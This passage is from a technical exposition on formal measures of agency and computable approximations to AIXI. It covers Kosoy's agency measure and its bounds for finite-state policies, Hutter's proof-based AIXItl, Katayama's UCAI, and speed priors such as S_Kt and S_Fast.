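Suppose π has a complexity of 900 bits. One interpretation takes 150 bits to describe, and under it no policy shorter than 700 bits scores as well as π, so it contributes 700 − 150 = 550 bits. Another takes 600 bits to describe, and under it no policy shorter than 900 bits scores as well, so it contributes 900 − 600 = 300 bits. The agency of π is therefore at least 550 bits.

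The contrived utility function does not raise the score under this measure. Let U_π reward every press that agrees with π, up to the first disagreement. Anyone who has a program for U_π can recover π by checking, after each history, which button is still rewarded. So U_π takes at least as many bits to describe as π, up to a constant. The first term can't exceed the 900 bits of π, so the difference is about 0. A machine rigged in favour of π also needs a long description, because that description has to contain π.

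The measure has four properties that are easy to check:

- AIXI has infinite agency, because no computable policy scores as high as AIXI does for ordinary discounted reward.
- A computable policy's agency is at most its complexity, because the policy is always one of its own rivals. Kosoy reads g(π) as the number of bits in the description of π that contribute to its agency.
- Some computable policies, of arbitrarily high complexity, have agency about equal to their complexity.
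- Changing the reference machine changes g by at most a constant.

With discounted reward and an ordinary machine fixed, the third property follows from what we know about scores. Only finitely many policies have up to n bits, so one of them has the highest score. Computable policies come arbitrarily close to the maximum but never reach it, so some longer policy does better. Among the policies that do better, we choose the shortest, or the highest-scoring of the shortest if there are several. No shorter policy can match its score, so the first term equals its full length, and the interpretation takes only a constant number of bits to describe.

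The definition requires an exact comparison of two policies' scores. Under the Solomonoff prior, whether π′ scores at least as high as π is a Π₂ question, so no general procedure can check which policies π′ qualify.

### Other versions of the measure

Kosoy also defines two close relatives. The first, g′, replaces the length of the simplest rival with log₂(1/p), where p is the chance that a policy drawn at random from a Solomonoff prior over policies scores at least as well as π. The second, g″, replaces the maximum over interpretations with an average, weighted towards simple ones:

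g″(π) = log₂ E[1/p], averaged over U and M.

The simplest rival alone has a chance of about 2^(−K), so g′ can't exceed g by more than a constant. g′ also can't exceed g″ by more than a constant, because the average includes the best interpretation with a weight of about 2^(−K(U, M)). It is an open problem whether all three are equal up to a constant. They could differ if many long policies scored well and were together more probable than the simplest one. Kosoy slightly prefers g because the third property is known only for g.

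A further version, g₀, fixes the prior and varies only the utility function. The utility functions that reach or nearly reach the maximum are candidates for the policy's goal. Nobody expects these candidates to be meaningful for a rock, but one might hope that they become meaningful as agency grows. Kosoy conjectured that if the same AIXI policy is optimal for two computable utility functions, then near any history one of them is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

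A reader soon asked whether one could change the utility on histories the optimal policy never reaches, and Kosoy agreed that this refutes the conjecture. For example, if AIXI never presses B first, we can set the utility of every history that begins with B to 0, and AIXI remains optimal. Another reader gave a counterexample that doesn't depend on unvisited histories. It uses two utility functions that both reward the length of an unbroken run of one observation at the start of a history, but in different ways. If the prior makes always taking one particular action the most likely way to produce such a run, which the reader considered natural, that policy is optimal for both functions. The policy is very simple, so its agency is low. The reader suspected, but could not show, that the same problem arises for policies of infinite agency.

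The remaining questions concern which values g takes. Random policies have high complexity but should not count as agents. Kosoy conjectures that if a program builds a policy from coin flips, the policy's average agency is at most about the length of the program. Another question is whether, for every n, there is a policy whose agency is at least n but not much more.

### The bound for n-state policies

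Problem 17.4 in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* restricts the policies to deterministic finite-state machines, like the ten-state machines earlier. With two observations and two buttons, the table that describes an n-state machine takes 2n · log₂(2n) bits. A policy's agency can't exceed its complexity, so an n-state policy has agency of at most order n log n.

Is this close to the truth, in the sense that for infinitely many n, some n-state policy has an agency of at least a fixed fraction of n? A policy can have a large table without having much agency. For example, if a machine's 1,000 states contain random button presses, its table takes thousands of bits to write down, but the presses may not serve any goal that takes fewer bits to describe.

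### Trying every machine

A commenter proposed a much smaller upper bound on g. For any n-state policy π and any interpretation (U, M), a program can try all state machines up to some maximum size of at least n states, measure how well each performs on U and M, and imitate the best. This program does at least as well as π, because π is one of the machines it tries. It needs a description of U and M, a description of the maximum size, and a fixed search procedure. The definition of g subtracts the length of the description of U and M, so the bound is the length of the description of the maximum size plus a constant.

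The program doesn't need the exact value of n. Any larger number N will do, since machines of up to N states include those with n states. So we can choose whichever number has the shortest description, as long as it is at least n. Working out how short this description can be involves the busy beaver function.

BB(k) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with k states and two symbols can take before halting when it starts on a blank tape. The first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. The sixth is larger than a tower of fifteen tens, 10^10^…^10. BB eventually grows faster than every computable function, because a computable upper bound on it would solve the halting problem. We could run any k-state machine for that many steps, and if it were still running, we would know that it never halts.

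The inverse function, BB⁻¹(n), is the smallest k for which BB(k) is at least n. It grows without limit, but more slowly than any computable function that does so.

| States n | Bits to store the table | BB⁻¹(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86 | 3 |
| 100 | about 1,500 | 4 |
| 1,000 | about 22,000 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | about 42 million | 5 |
| 1,000,000,000 | about 62 billion | 6 |

The commenter's bound was of order BB⁻¹(n). It should strictly use a version of the function that counts bits of program instead of states, because the search program has to contain the description of N in bits. A table for a five-state Turing machine takes about 46 bits, while the number 47,176,870 takes only 26 bits in binary. So writing n in binary takes fewer bits than describing a busy beaver unless n is astronomically large. Either way, if the proposal works, the agency of a 1,000-state policy is perhaps a dozen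 or two bits plus a constant, rather than 22,000 bits.

### Two obstacles

The one obstacle the commenter saw was that a computable utility function returns a real number to any requested accuracy, and no program can always tell which of two such numbers is larger. The commenter suggested requiring each utility function to come with a program that takes two histories and reports which has the higher utility, and concluded that the agents in any such class of machines would then be uncomputably small.

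The first of Kosoy's two replies was that measuring performance is uncomputable in any case, because it involves the Solomonoff prior. Some bits of Ω make an approximation possible, but they lengthen the description, so the search program is no longer as short as the proposal claimed.

The second reply was about the remedy. If a program can compare the utilities of any two histories, then utility can depend only on finitely many time steps. The program has to halt, so it reads only part of each history. Because there are finitely many actions and observations, some fixed number of steps, say 50, is enough for every pair. The program reports a tie when it compares a history with itself, and it can't distinguish that history from any other with the same first 50 steps, so they must all have the same utility.

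Even ordinary discounting breaks this rule, because a reward at step 51 still has weight 2^(−51). If only 50 steps count, a finite table can specify an optimal policy. The first term in the definition of g can then never exceed the length of this table, however good π is. Kosoy inferred that the measure would have an upper bound and doubted that it would be useful.

The commenter conceded that they had missed the point made in the first reply, and called the machine M a more serious obstacle than the utility function U. They asked for a working example of an interpretation under which some state machine performs well in a way that is hard to detect. They also maintained that something was wrong if nobody could decide whether the endless sequences 000… and 111… have the same utility. Perhaps one could require a utility function to settle a suitable class of statements, such as whether a history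 matching one pattern is preferable to every history matching another.

Kosoy's last answer addressed only comparison. Exact comparison may be undecidable, but this is not a defect as long as comparison within any given margin is possible. Anyone who wants exact comparison for periodic sequences can require a finite-state machine to define the utility function, as the version of ADAM with bounded computation already does. When such a machine reads a periodic history, its rewards eventually become periodic, so their discounted sum is an exact fraction. For example, rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0, … with weights 2^(−t) add up to 2/3.

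This makes single histories comparable but not policies, because a policy's score still depends on infinitely many programs, some of which never respond. Under a computable prior, a program can evaluate every machine on the list, and it can do so exactly if utilities depend on finitely many steps and probabilities are rational. The commenter's proposal then works as stated. So the first reply matters most, but it doesn't settle how many bits of Ω the search needs.

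### What the search costs

The search with a rounded best score gives an answer. The exchange does not include the derivation, which uses only the method described earlier for choosing from a finite list.

For a fixed interpretation (U, M) and an n-state policy π, let V* be the highest score of any machine with up to N states, where N is easily described and at least n. Given the first k binary digits of V* as advice, the search finds a policy whose score falls short of V* by less than 2^(1−k). If π falls short by at least that much, the new policy is at least as good as π and counts as a rival.

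Its description contains U and M, the size N, the k digits and a marker for where they end, and a constant amount of search code. Subtracting K(U, M) leaves

contribution of (U, M) ≤ K(N) + k + K(k) + constant, with k about 1 + log₂(1/gap),

where the gap is the difference between V* and the score of π. If N is much larger than n, V* can only be higher and the gap wider, so choosing a large N with a short description does no harm.

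The commenter's proposal therefore works, with a penalty of about log₂(1/gap) bits. Suppose a 1,000-state policy scores a millionth below the best machine of its size. The search needs 21 digits, about 10 bits to mark their end, and at most about 16 bits for the size and the constant. This is far less than the 22,000 bits in the table.

The bound on a policy's agency is low unless its gap is extremely small on some interpretation. Ignoring the constant, a 1,000-state policy can have an agency of 500 bits only if it scores less than about 2^(−470) below the best 1,000-state machine on some interpretation. A policy that is the best of its size has no gap, and the search is not guaranteed to match it for any k.

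### A policy that spells out Ω

Some policies do escape, and they provide the example the commenter asked for. The following construction is again derived from earlier results and is not a published theorem. It uses an environment that can be described without the digits of Ω, but good play in it requires them.

The agent's presses spell out a binary fraction, with A for 0 and B for 1. Pressing A gives no reward. When the agent presses B, the environment starts computing rising lower bounds on Ω. Once a bound exceeds the fraction spelled so far, the environment gives a reward of 1 and waits for the next press. If the fraction is larger than Ω, no bound ever exceeds it, and the environment computes forever without responding. The reward at press t has weight 2^(−t), and only the first n presses count. If the interaction stops, the remaining rewards count as zero.

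Suppose that Ω begins 0.101 and that n is 3.

| Presses | Fraction spelled | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, B | 0.011 | 3/8 |
| B, A, A | 0.100 | 1/2 |
| B, A, B | 0.101 | 5/8 |
| B, B, A or B, B, B | more than Ω | 1/2 |

The total reward equals the fraction the agent spells, as long as that fraction stays below Ω. An agent that overshoots keeps only what it earned before the mistake. So the highest possible total is the number given by the first n digits of Ω. If the nth digit is a 1, as it is for infinitely many n, the agent can earn this total only by spelling those n digits exactly.

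The rest of the prior must not disturb this, because a policy that made a mistake in the special environment might make up for it in other environments. To prevent that, we can use Leike and Hutter's trick for making all policies tie over a finite lifetime. We build a machine that runs the special environment when its program begins with 0. When the program begins with 1, the machine reads n bits, each of which determines whether to swap the buttons for one of the first n presses, and passes the rest of the program to an ordinary machine.

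Every policy then earns the same expected reward from the ordinary environments over the first n presses. The machine is still universal, since a 1 followed by n zeros lets it run any ordinary program unchanged. A policy's score is now half its total in the special environment, plus an amount that is the same for all policies.

Consider the policy that presses the first n digits of Ω in order. It needs only n states, one for each digit, since nothing after the nth press matters. Any rival that scores as well must make the same n presses. A program that contains the rival and the number n can therefore print the first n digits of Ω, and by Chaitin's theorem no such program is much shorter than n bits. The rival has a complexity of at least n − K(n), up to a constant. To describe the utility function and the machine we need only the number n and a constant amount of code, because the environment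 computes its lower bounds on Ω by itself. Subtracting gives

g(π) ≥ n − 2K(n) − constant.

For n near 1,000, K(n) is at most about 16 bits, so the agency is at least about 970 bits minus the constant. This lower bound grows in proportion to n, so the answer to the second question in problem 17.4 is yes, and an upper bound of order BB⁻¹(n) can't hold. The upper bound of order n log n is too high by at most a logarithmic factor, but the argument doesn't show whether that factor can be removed.

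The same policies also help show how densely the values of g lie. Printing n digits of Ω takes at most about n + K(n) bits, so the agency of the policy that prints them lies between n − 2K(n) and n + K(n), up to constants. The suitable values of n are never far apart, because a long run of zeros would make Ω compressible. So for every m, some policy has agency between m and m + O(log m).

Every utility in this construction is a fraction with n binary digits and depends on n presses, so a program can compare any two of them exactly. The construction therefore already applies the commenter's remedy, and the proposal still fails, which confirms that the barrier is the prior. The construction also limits Kosoy's second reply. The first term is bounded for each utility function that depends on finitely many steps, but the bound rises with the number of steps. Since a large number can have a short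 description, the measure has no upper limit over all such utility functions.

The construction relies on being free to choose M. It does not apply to g₀ with an ordinary machine, where the other environments are not neutral and may outweigh the special one. The search still gives an upper bound for that version, but showing that some n-state policies exceed it would require a different argument.

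### Strong policies with short descriptions

Another commenter objected that ADAM can give a low value to very capable agents. Explicit optimisation is a short algorithm. Suppose we approximate AIXI for some utility function Û with a program that has an accuracy setting n. The program could be AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, which limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. Its complexity is about

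C + K(Û) + K(n),

where C is the length of the general algorithm. Higher settings give better approximations, and a very high setting can have a very short description. The commenter used the Ackermann function, a computable function that grows extremely fast. A(3, 3) is only 61, but A(4, 4) is about 2^(2^(2^65536)). To specify A(k, k) we need only k, or about log₂ k bits, and a fixed program for the function.

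Call this policy π and set n = A(k, k). To bound its agency, the commenter kept the prior fixed and let Ū be the utility function on which π gets its highest value. There are two cases:

1. Ū is at most C bits simpler than Û, or more complex than it. The policy π is its own rival, so its agency is at most C + K(Û) + log₂ k − K(Ū), which is at most 2C + log₂ k.
2. Ū is more than C bits simpler than Û. Take the same algorithm with the same setting, but aim it at Ū. If it pursues Ū at least as well as π does, it is a rival of complexity C + K(Ū) + log₂ k. The agency of π is then at most C + log₂ k.

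In both cases the goal's complexity cancels out. If C is 1,000 bits and k is 16, the agency is at most about 2,004 bits, whether the goal takes ten bits to describe or ten million. Yet the policy simulates more possible worlds, and for longer, than any physical computer could.

The second case assumes that a program aimed at Ū pursues Ū at least as well as a program aimed at something else. The commenter did not claim this for every utility function and every k, and presented the argument as a heuristic. But an exception would be odd, and it would be disappointing if the measure worked only because of exceptions. The commenter also noted that an approximation limited to A(k, k) steps misses some short programs that run longer before halting. It would be just as odd if ADAM depended on these programs.

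The policy that spells out Ω suggests that it does depend on them. That policy ignores its observations and replays a stored list of presses without planning, yet its agency grows in proportion to the length of the list. For large n, it exceeds the commenter's bound for the AIXI approximation with any fixed k. This is because K measures a program's length, not its running time. A rival can do more planning without a longer program, so planning adds at most a constant to any policy's agency. Only information that cannot be computed, such as the digits of Ω, can raise it further.

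Kosoy accepted the objection as important and already known, and said it was why ADAM without limits on computation should be only a toy model. A more realistic version would replace K with a complexity measure that also accounts for computing time, ideally one based on a *frugal universal prior*, a prior broad enough to describe the world but practical to compute with. Both results about small machines would then need new proofs. The search for the best machine has a short program but waits longer than any computable function of k allows, so it would no longer be a low-complexity rival. The environment that checks digits of Ω can also take that long to deliver its reward, so such a prior would probably exclude it or give it very little weight.

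Kosoy later reviewed work that followed the agenda and listed progress on several other directions, including time complexity and hidden rewards, but no new results on ADAM.

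## Ranking policies by proved lower bounds

Advice bits can settle a comparison, but no program can produce an unlimited supply of them. A program can, however, search for a proof that a policy scores at least 0.45, even if nobody can compute the exact score. Marcus Hutter's agent AIXI*tl* uses such proofs to choose its actions. At each step, it runs many programs and follows the one with the highest proved lower bound on its own future reward. The letters t and l stand for limits on the programs' running time and length. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) introduced the method, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) discusses its computational demands and weaknesses.

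### Policies that come with a claim

A more obvious way to make AIXI computable is to drop every environment whose program is longer than l bits or takes more than t steps to respond. Hutter considers this first and finds it useless in practice, because the agent still has to plan by brute force. With two buttons, two possible observations and a plan of 20 steps, the interaction could go 4^20, or about 10^12, ways, and the agent has to evaluate each of them in up to 2^l environments. In chess, such an agent would beat any player that searches all moves by brute force in time t, but Hutter notes that those players play very poorly.

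AIXItl limits the policies instead. A policy can use any shortcut that fits within the limits, and its value still depends on every environment in the Solomonoff prior. The discussion site LessWrong and the review *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) describe AIXItl as a version of AIXI that considers fewer environments. This description is closer to the approach Hutter rejected than to the one he adopted.

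Each candidate is a program that reads the history and outputs an action together with a number, its *claim*. The claim is *valid* if it never exceeds the program's true value:

w(p, h) ≤ V(p, h) for every possible history h,

where w(p, h) is the claim of program p after history h, and V(p, h) is the prior-weighted reward that p would earn if it chose all actions from then on. V(p, h) is the numerator of the score after a history.

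Claims have to be lower bounds because, as with scores, a finite computation can confirm a lower bound but in general can't confirm an upper bound. Rewards also have to be nonnegative. A claim of 0 is then always valid, so a program can output 0 whenever it has no better bound.

Some candidates have claims that are easy to prove valid. For example, a program can check its claim at every step and output 0 if the check fails. Hutter also describes a series of programs in which the i-th program approximates the best achievable value from below for i steps, then outputs the bound it has reached and the corresponding action. As i grows, their claims converge to the best achievable value after each history. Some histories need a much larger i than others, but AIXItl can follow a different program at each step.

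### The algorithm and its cost

The algorithm has a third limit, l_P, on the length of proofs. It works as follows:

1. Write out every string of l_P bits and check whether it encodes a proof, in a fixed formal system, that some program's claims are valid. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard every program longer than l bits.
3. Give each remaining program t steps of computation per press. If it needs more, stop it and use a claim of 0 and an arbitrary action instead.
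4. Run all remaining programs on the history so far.
5. Find the program with the highest claim and take its action.
6. Add the action and the environment's response to the history, then go back to step 4.

The first three steps set up the agent, and the rest repeat for every press. The programs keep their working memory between presses, so they don't have to start again each time. They must also read the actions AIXItl took, because these may differ from the ones they proposed.

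Each press takes on the order of 2^l · t steps of computation. If l is 30 bits, which is less than four characters of text, there are about a billion programs to run. If each may run for a million steps, one press takes about 10^15 steps, or 12 days on a computer that performs a billion steps per second. Each additional bit doubles this, so one press at l = 40 takes about 35 years.

The setup takes far more computation. There are 2^(l_P) strings to check, and each check takes about l_P² steps. With l_P = 100, that is about 10^34 steps, or 400 million years at 10^18 steps per second. But 100 bits is only about 12 characters, hardly enough to state what needs proving, since the statement contains the program itself. For proofs of 1,000 bits, the setup takes about 10^307 steps. Hutter mentions a related construction that removes the factor 2^l, but it adds an even larger fixed number of steps.

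### What the theorem guarantees

By Hutter's optimality theorem, AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than every program p that has at most l bits, takes at most t steps per press, and has a proof of at most l_P bits that its claims are valid. By definition, this means that after every possible history, the claim on which AIXItl acts is at least as high as p's. The theorem holds because p passes the first three steps, so it is among the candidates, and AIXItl always picks the candidate with the highest claim.

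"Better" in this theorem means "has higher claims". A program that plays perfectly but always outputs a claim of 0 is no better in this sense than any other candidate. Two programs are incomparable if each has the higher claim after some histories. We can refute the statement that one program is better than another by finding a single history where the first program's claim is lower, but in general we can't confirm it, because there are infinitely many histories to check.

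Hutter concludes that if some program within the limits outperforms human intelligence, AIXItl will too, apart from a very large constant factor in computing time. He lists as a limitation that the program must output justified claims of high expected reward as well as good actions. He doubts that a sufficiently complex policy could produce good actions without some process of justifying them, but concedes that this process might not yield a bound on expected reward within a reasonable time. For example, a chess program may choose a move by a sound evaluation of the position but have no way to turn that evaluation into a proof about all computable environments.

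The theorem also doesn't guarantee that AIXItl earns as much as claimed. A valid claim is a lower bound on what a program would earn if it stayed in charge, but another program may take over at the next press. Suppose the agent is practically certain of its environment, and the first press earns nothing. From the second press on, always pressing A earns 0.6 in total, while pressing B earns 0.1 once and ends all further reward. One program always presses A, with a claim of 0.6 before the first press and 0 afterwards. Another always presses B, with a claim of 0.1 until it has collected that reward. All these claims are valid. If there are no other candidates, AIXItl follows the first program on the first press and the second program on the second press, and earns 0.1.

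Other candidates might prevent this, such as a version of the first program that keeps its claims high, but that version may exceed one of the limits. Hutter discusses the similar difficulty that a program may be unable to continue a strategy another program began. In chess, for example, taking over another player's game is usually very hard, but replacing a weak player between games is easy.

Someone who compares two complete policies before the first press can avoid this problem by following the winner throughout. For each policy, they search all proofs of up to l_P bits for the highest lower bound on its score, and they choose the policy with the higher bound. The chosen policy is then certain to score at least that much.

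### A better policy with a lower proved score

Suppose π₁ has a true score of 0.7, with 0.3 from environments that respond quickly and 0.4 from environments that compute for a trillion steps before giving a reward. π₂ has a true score of 0.5, with 0.45 from the fast environments and 0.05 from the slow ones. In a fast environment, a short proof can record the whole computation that leads to a reward. If short proofs cover only the fast environments, the provable scores are 0.3 for π₁ and 0.45 for π₂. We would then choose π₂, whose true score is 0.2 lower, even though both bounds are correct.

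The loss is at most the better policy's true score minus its provable score. Here, π₂ scores at least 0.45, which is more than π₁'s provable 0.3, so the loss is less than 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. But in general we can't compute this difference, so we can't use the bound to tell how good our choice is.

Longer proofs bring some of the slow environments within reach:

| Share of slow-environment reward that is provable | Provable score of π₁ | Provable score of π₂ | Choice |
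|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.45 | π₂ |
| A quarter | 0.40 | 0.46 | π₂ |
| Three quarters | 0.60 | 0.49 | π₁ |

As with dovetailing, the ranking is final once the bound for π₁ exceeds 0.5, but nothing indicates when this has happened.

The advantage of proofs over dovetailing is that they can establish a reward without running the program that produces it. Hutter's example is a task such as computing the digits of π, for which there may be a short, slow program and a long, fast one. The short program has much more weight in the prior. If we can prove that both print the same digits, we can run the fast program and count the weight of the slow one. A few such proofs could raise the provable score of policy π₁ from 0.3 to nearly 0.7 without increasing the running time.

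In AIXItl, the other two limits, l and t, can also change the ranking. If the program for π₁ has 35 bits and l is 30, AIXItl discards it, however high its claims are. If the program needs two million steps to compute its claim and t is one million, AIXItl replaces the claim with 0. A program that checks its own claims needs only a short proof of validity, but it has to finish the checks within t steps. So lowering l_P may favour such programs, and lowering t may favour programs whose validity someone has proved in advance.

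Which programs AIXItl admits also depends on the choice of formal system. A program's claims could all be valid, but AIXItl would never admit the program if the chosen axioms cannot prove their validity. Stronger axioms might provide the missing proof, or shorten an existing one enough to fit within l_P. But if the axioms are inconsistent, they prove every statement, including that a program that always claims the maximum never overstates its value. With a large enough l_P, AIXItl would then follow such a program, however badly it acts.

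### A game with hidden hashes

*How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* describes a simple game that AIXItl might never learn to play. In each round, the agent sees a random-looking 512-bit string h and presses 0 or 1. It then sees a 256-bit string s whose *hash* is h. A hash function scrambles its input in a way that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Pressing 1 always earns a dollar, and pressing 0 earns nothing.

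The most heavily weighted environments that fit the history store a string s for each round and print its hash h first. Before AIXItl can count the reward from such an environment in the current round, it must prove that the new h is the hash of some 256-bit string. At most one in 2^256 of all 512-bit strings is such a hash, and a valid claim has to hold for every possible h. The pattern in earlier rounds doesn't prove that the new h is a hash, and trying all possible inputs would take far too long.

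AIXItl can still count environments that store the new h directly and treat the current round as an exception. Storing h takes about 256 more bits, so these environments have about 2^(−256) times the weight. Some of them also change the payment for that round and reward pressing 0 instead of 1. If the reference machine gives these more weight than the rest, AIXItl presses 0. Playing more rounds doesn't help, because each new h can be treated as another exception.

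A commenter objected that AIXItl should handle this game, because the payment doesn't depend on how h and s are related. The commenter argued that if AIXItl failed here, it would also fail if both strings were random noise. The reply was that failing to prove that h is a hash affects AIXItl just as a reliable signal that h isn't a hash would, and such a signal would mean that the game had changed.

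The argument is informal, and the objection is plausible for most machines, since reversing the payment for one round should take extra code. Even if AIXItl presses the right button, its claim leaves out nearly all of the prior weight that makes this button the right one. Hutter gives a similar example with encrypted messages, which AIXI can learn to decrypt from very little data because it ignores computing time. AIXItl would have to factor a large number first, and no practical amount of setup time would be enough for that.

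### Later variants

Hutter expects AIXItl's behaviour to approach AIXI's "in some sense" as all three limits grow. Wyeth and Hutter cite a theorem from a 2024 textbook on universal artificial intelligence for this convergence, and add that the convergence depends on the strength of the proof system. The argument relies on approximating values from below. Wyeth and Hutter's worst-case score can also be approximated from below, so the same approach extends to utility functions other than sums of reward.

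A second approach, *reflective AIXI*, doesn't use proofs of value. Wyeth and Hutter recommend it in their work on embeddedness. It uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it, and answers at random where any fixed answer would lead to a contradiction. One such oracle is limit computable, so reflective AIXI has a randomized anytime algorithm. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a better computability result than anyone has shown for AIXI. But the algorithm's provisional answers don't come with a guaranteed lower bound, as AIXItl's claims do, and the ideal agent still has unlimited computing power.

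AIXItl's time limit t applies to each candidate, while AIXItl itself may take 2^l times as long. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) instead counts all of the agent's work, including reading observations, choosing what to compute and storing the results. It measures a task's complexity by the length of the shortest additional input that lets the agent reach a required performance within its work budget. Searching for proofs and running a billion candidates would also count against that budget.

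Katayama (2018), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, removes the limits on length and running time by changing the language used to write environments. His agent, *Unlimited Computable AI* (UCAI), uses a language in which every program halts, such as a typed lambda calculus, so it never waits forever for an environment's output. The total weight of the programs not yet examined shrinks at a known rate, so UCAI can compute upper as well as lower bounds, and Katayama proves that it can determine the value of each action to any accuracy.

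If two actions tied exactly, UCAI would still compare digits forever. Katayama therefore reduces the weight of each environment by a random fraction of at most about 2^(−64). He proves that the agent can then find the best action with probability 1. If it has to act by a deadline, it can choose at random among the actions still tied on the digits computed so far.

The same method would work for two complete policies that act differently after some history both can reach. Some environment then gives them different rewards, so an exact tie has probability zero when the weights are random. If the scores are nearly equal, though, the random bits may determine which policy ranks higher.

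Katayama calls UCAI more powerful than AIXItl because its language can simulate any Turing machine with a time limit and its programs can have any length. This comparison applies to the approach of limiting environments, which Hutter rejected. The claimed values in the proof-based AIXItl refer to the full Solomonoff prior, while UCAI's values refer to a prior containing only the environments its language can express. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* adds that UCAI, like AIXItl, needs too much computing time to be practical.

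Katayama argues that the smaller prior excludes little that matters. It leaves out environments that may compute forever before responding to a press, but an environment it includes can still store a Turing machine's tape and run one step of the machine at each press.

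## Replacing the prior with one that can be computed

Katayama's agent can compute values because every environment in its prior is certain to respond. An agent can also compute values under any prior whose probabilities a program can compute to any accuracy. But the comparison then shows which policy is better under the new prior, and the order may be reversed under the Solomonoff prior.

### What becomes computable

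Suppose a program can compute the probability of any sequence of rewards, given the agent's presses. To score a policy for the two-button agent to within about a millionth, we can ignore everything after the 20th press. That leaves 2^20, or about a million, possible reward sequences. For each one, we work out what the policy would press, compute the sequence's probability and multiply it by the discounted reward. The sum is the policy's score. Unlike dovetailing, this calculation has a definite end. A program can therefore compare any two policies to within any margin, although it still can't recognise every exact tie.

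*From AGI to ASI* describes Solomonoff induction as the most data-efficient method on average over all computable environments. Putnam's argument shows that every computable probability measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence. A computable substitute for the Solomonoff prior therefore has to neglect some computable environments, and a policy's good performance in them does not count toward its score.

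### Charging for running time

One way to neglect environments is to give less weight to slow programs. Leonid Levin's measure Kt adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

Kt(x) = min [ |p| + log₂ t(p, x) ], over all programs p that print x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program.

The logarithm comes from a search procedure that *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) uses to define its priors. In phase i, the search runs every program p of up to i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps. A 10-bit program, for example, gets 32 steps in phase 15 and 64 in phase 16. Program p prints x by phase i exactly when |p| + log₂ t(p, x) is at most i, so Kt(x), rounded up, is the number of the first phase in which a program prints x.

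Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first *speed prior* in 2002. Filan and colleagues call it S_Fast and compare it with a variant of their own, S_Kt:

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−i) · 2^(−|p|), summed over all phases i and all programs p that print x in phase i,

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x), summed over all programs p that print x.

Schmidhuber's prior, S_Fast(x), equals the sum of 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x), up to a constant factor. Both it and S_Kt divide each program's weight by its running time, but S_Fast applies the length penalty 2^(−|p|) twice, while S_Kt applies it once.

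Both definitions cover only sequence prediction. To score policies with S_Kt, we can divide each reward's contribution by the number of steps the environment's program has taken by the time it prints that reward. For S_Fast, we can similarly add up the contributions phase by phase.

### A ranking that reverses

Suppose "always A" and "always B" earn the same rewards in all environments except two. One environment gives a reward of 1 if the first press is A. Its program has 20 bits and runs for 2^30 steps (about a billion) before giving the reward. The other gives a reward of 1 if the first press is B. Its program has 35 bits and runs for 2^10 steps (about a thousand). Neither gives any reward afterwards.

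| Prior | Weight where A pays | Weight where B pays | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | 2^(−20) | 2^(−35) | "Always A" |
| S_Kt | 2^(−50) | 2^(−45) | "Always B" |
| S_Fast | about 2^(−70) | about 2^(−80) | "Always A" |

Under the Solomonoff prior, the environment that rewards A counts 32,768 times as much as the other. Under S_Kt it counts 1/32 as much, so the ranking reverses. S_Fast is also a speed prior, but under it that environment counts 1,024 times as much as the other, so the ranking returns to the original order.

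The outcome depends on how heavily running time is penalized relative to length. If each doubling of the running time adds c bits to the penalty, the two penalties are 20 + 30c and 35 + 10c, which are equal at c = 3/4. S_Kt has c = 1, so "always B" wins. S_Fast doubles the penalty for length, which has the same effect on the ranking as c = 1/2, so the ranking reverses.

The reference machine also matters more than before, because it now affects running times as well as program lengths. Filan and colleagues assume only that their machine simulates others with at most a polynomial slowdown. A machine with a built-in shortcut might run the first program in 2^20 steps. The penalty for that environment under S_Kt would then fall from 50 bits to 40, and "always A" would win.

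### Computing the scores

The S_Kt score is computable because rewards that arrive after T steps can contribute at most 1/T in total. To score a policy to within 1/1000, we run every program for 1,000 steps. But a program may read one bit at each step, so there could be 2^1000 programs to run.

S_Fast is much cheaper. Filan and colleagues show that the first k phases of the search take 2^(k+1) · (k − 1) + 2 steps. What remains after that is at most 2^(−k) for S_Fast and at most 2/(k + 1) for S_Kt. An accuracy of 0.01 therefore takes 7 phases, or 1,538 steps, for S_Fast. For S_Kt the same method takes 199 phases, or about 3 × 10^62 steps. (These counts leave out the policy's own computation.)

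In the example with the two environments, the S_Fast scores differ by about 2^(−70). The search is certain to have separated them after 72 phases, which take about 7 × 10^23 steps in total, or eight days at 10^18 steps per second. The S_Kt scores differ by much more, about 2^(−46), but separating them this way could take 2^48 phases, and the number of steps doubles with each phase.

Filan and colleagues prove that a program can approximate S_Fast(x) to any fixed relative accuracy in time exponential in the length of the sequence x. Their bound for S_Kt(x) is doubly exponential. Neither approximation is possible in polynomial time. If one were, a fast program could print an adversarial sequence like Putnam's, but both priors learn every sequence that a fast program can print. It is not known how far the upper bounds can be lowered.

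Dividing by the running time can only reduce a program's contribution, so a policy's S_Kt score is also a computable lower bound on its Solomonoff score. More computation doesn't close the gap between the two, because the division permanently reduces the weight of slow programs.

Speed priors also have missing probability. A program needs at least n steps to print n symbols, so under S_Kt all sequences of length n together have a probability of at most 1/n. If stopping counts as zero reward, the missing probability acts as a second discount, so a reward at the hundredth press contributes at most 1/100 of its usual discounted value.

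### What the speed priors can learn

Filan and colleagues prove a loss bound for predictors based on S_Kt. Suppose the data come from a source whose probabilities a polynomial-time program can estimate to within a constant factor. Let L be the expected loss over n predictions of someone who knows the source. The S_Kt predictor's expected loss exceeds L by at most

2D + 2√(L · D),

where D grows no faster than a constant times log n. If D is 14 and the informed predictor expects 350 errors, the S_Kt predictor expects at most 28 + 140 = 168 more. If the informed predictor makes no errors, the bound is 28.

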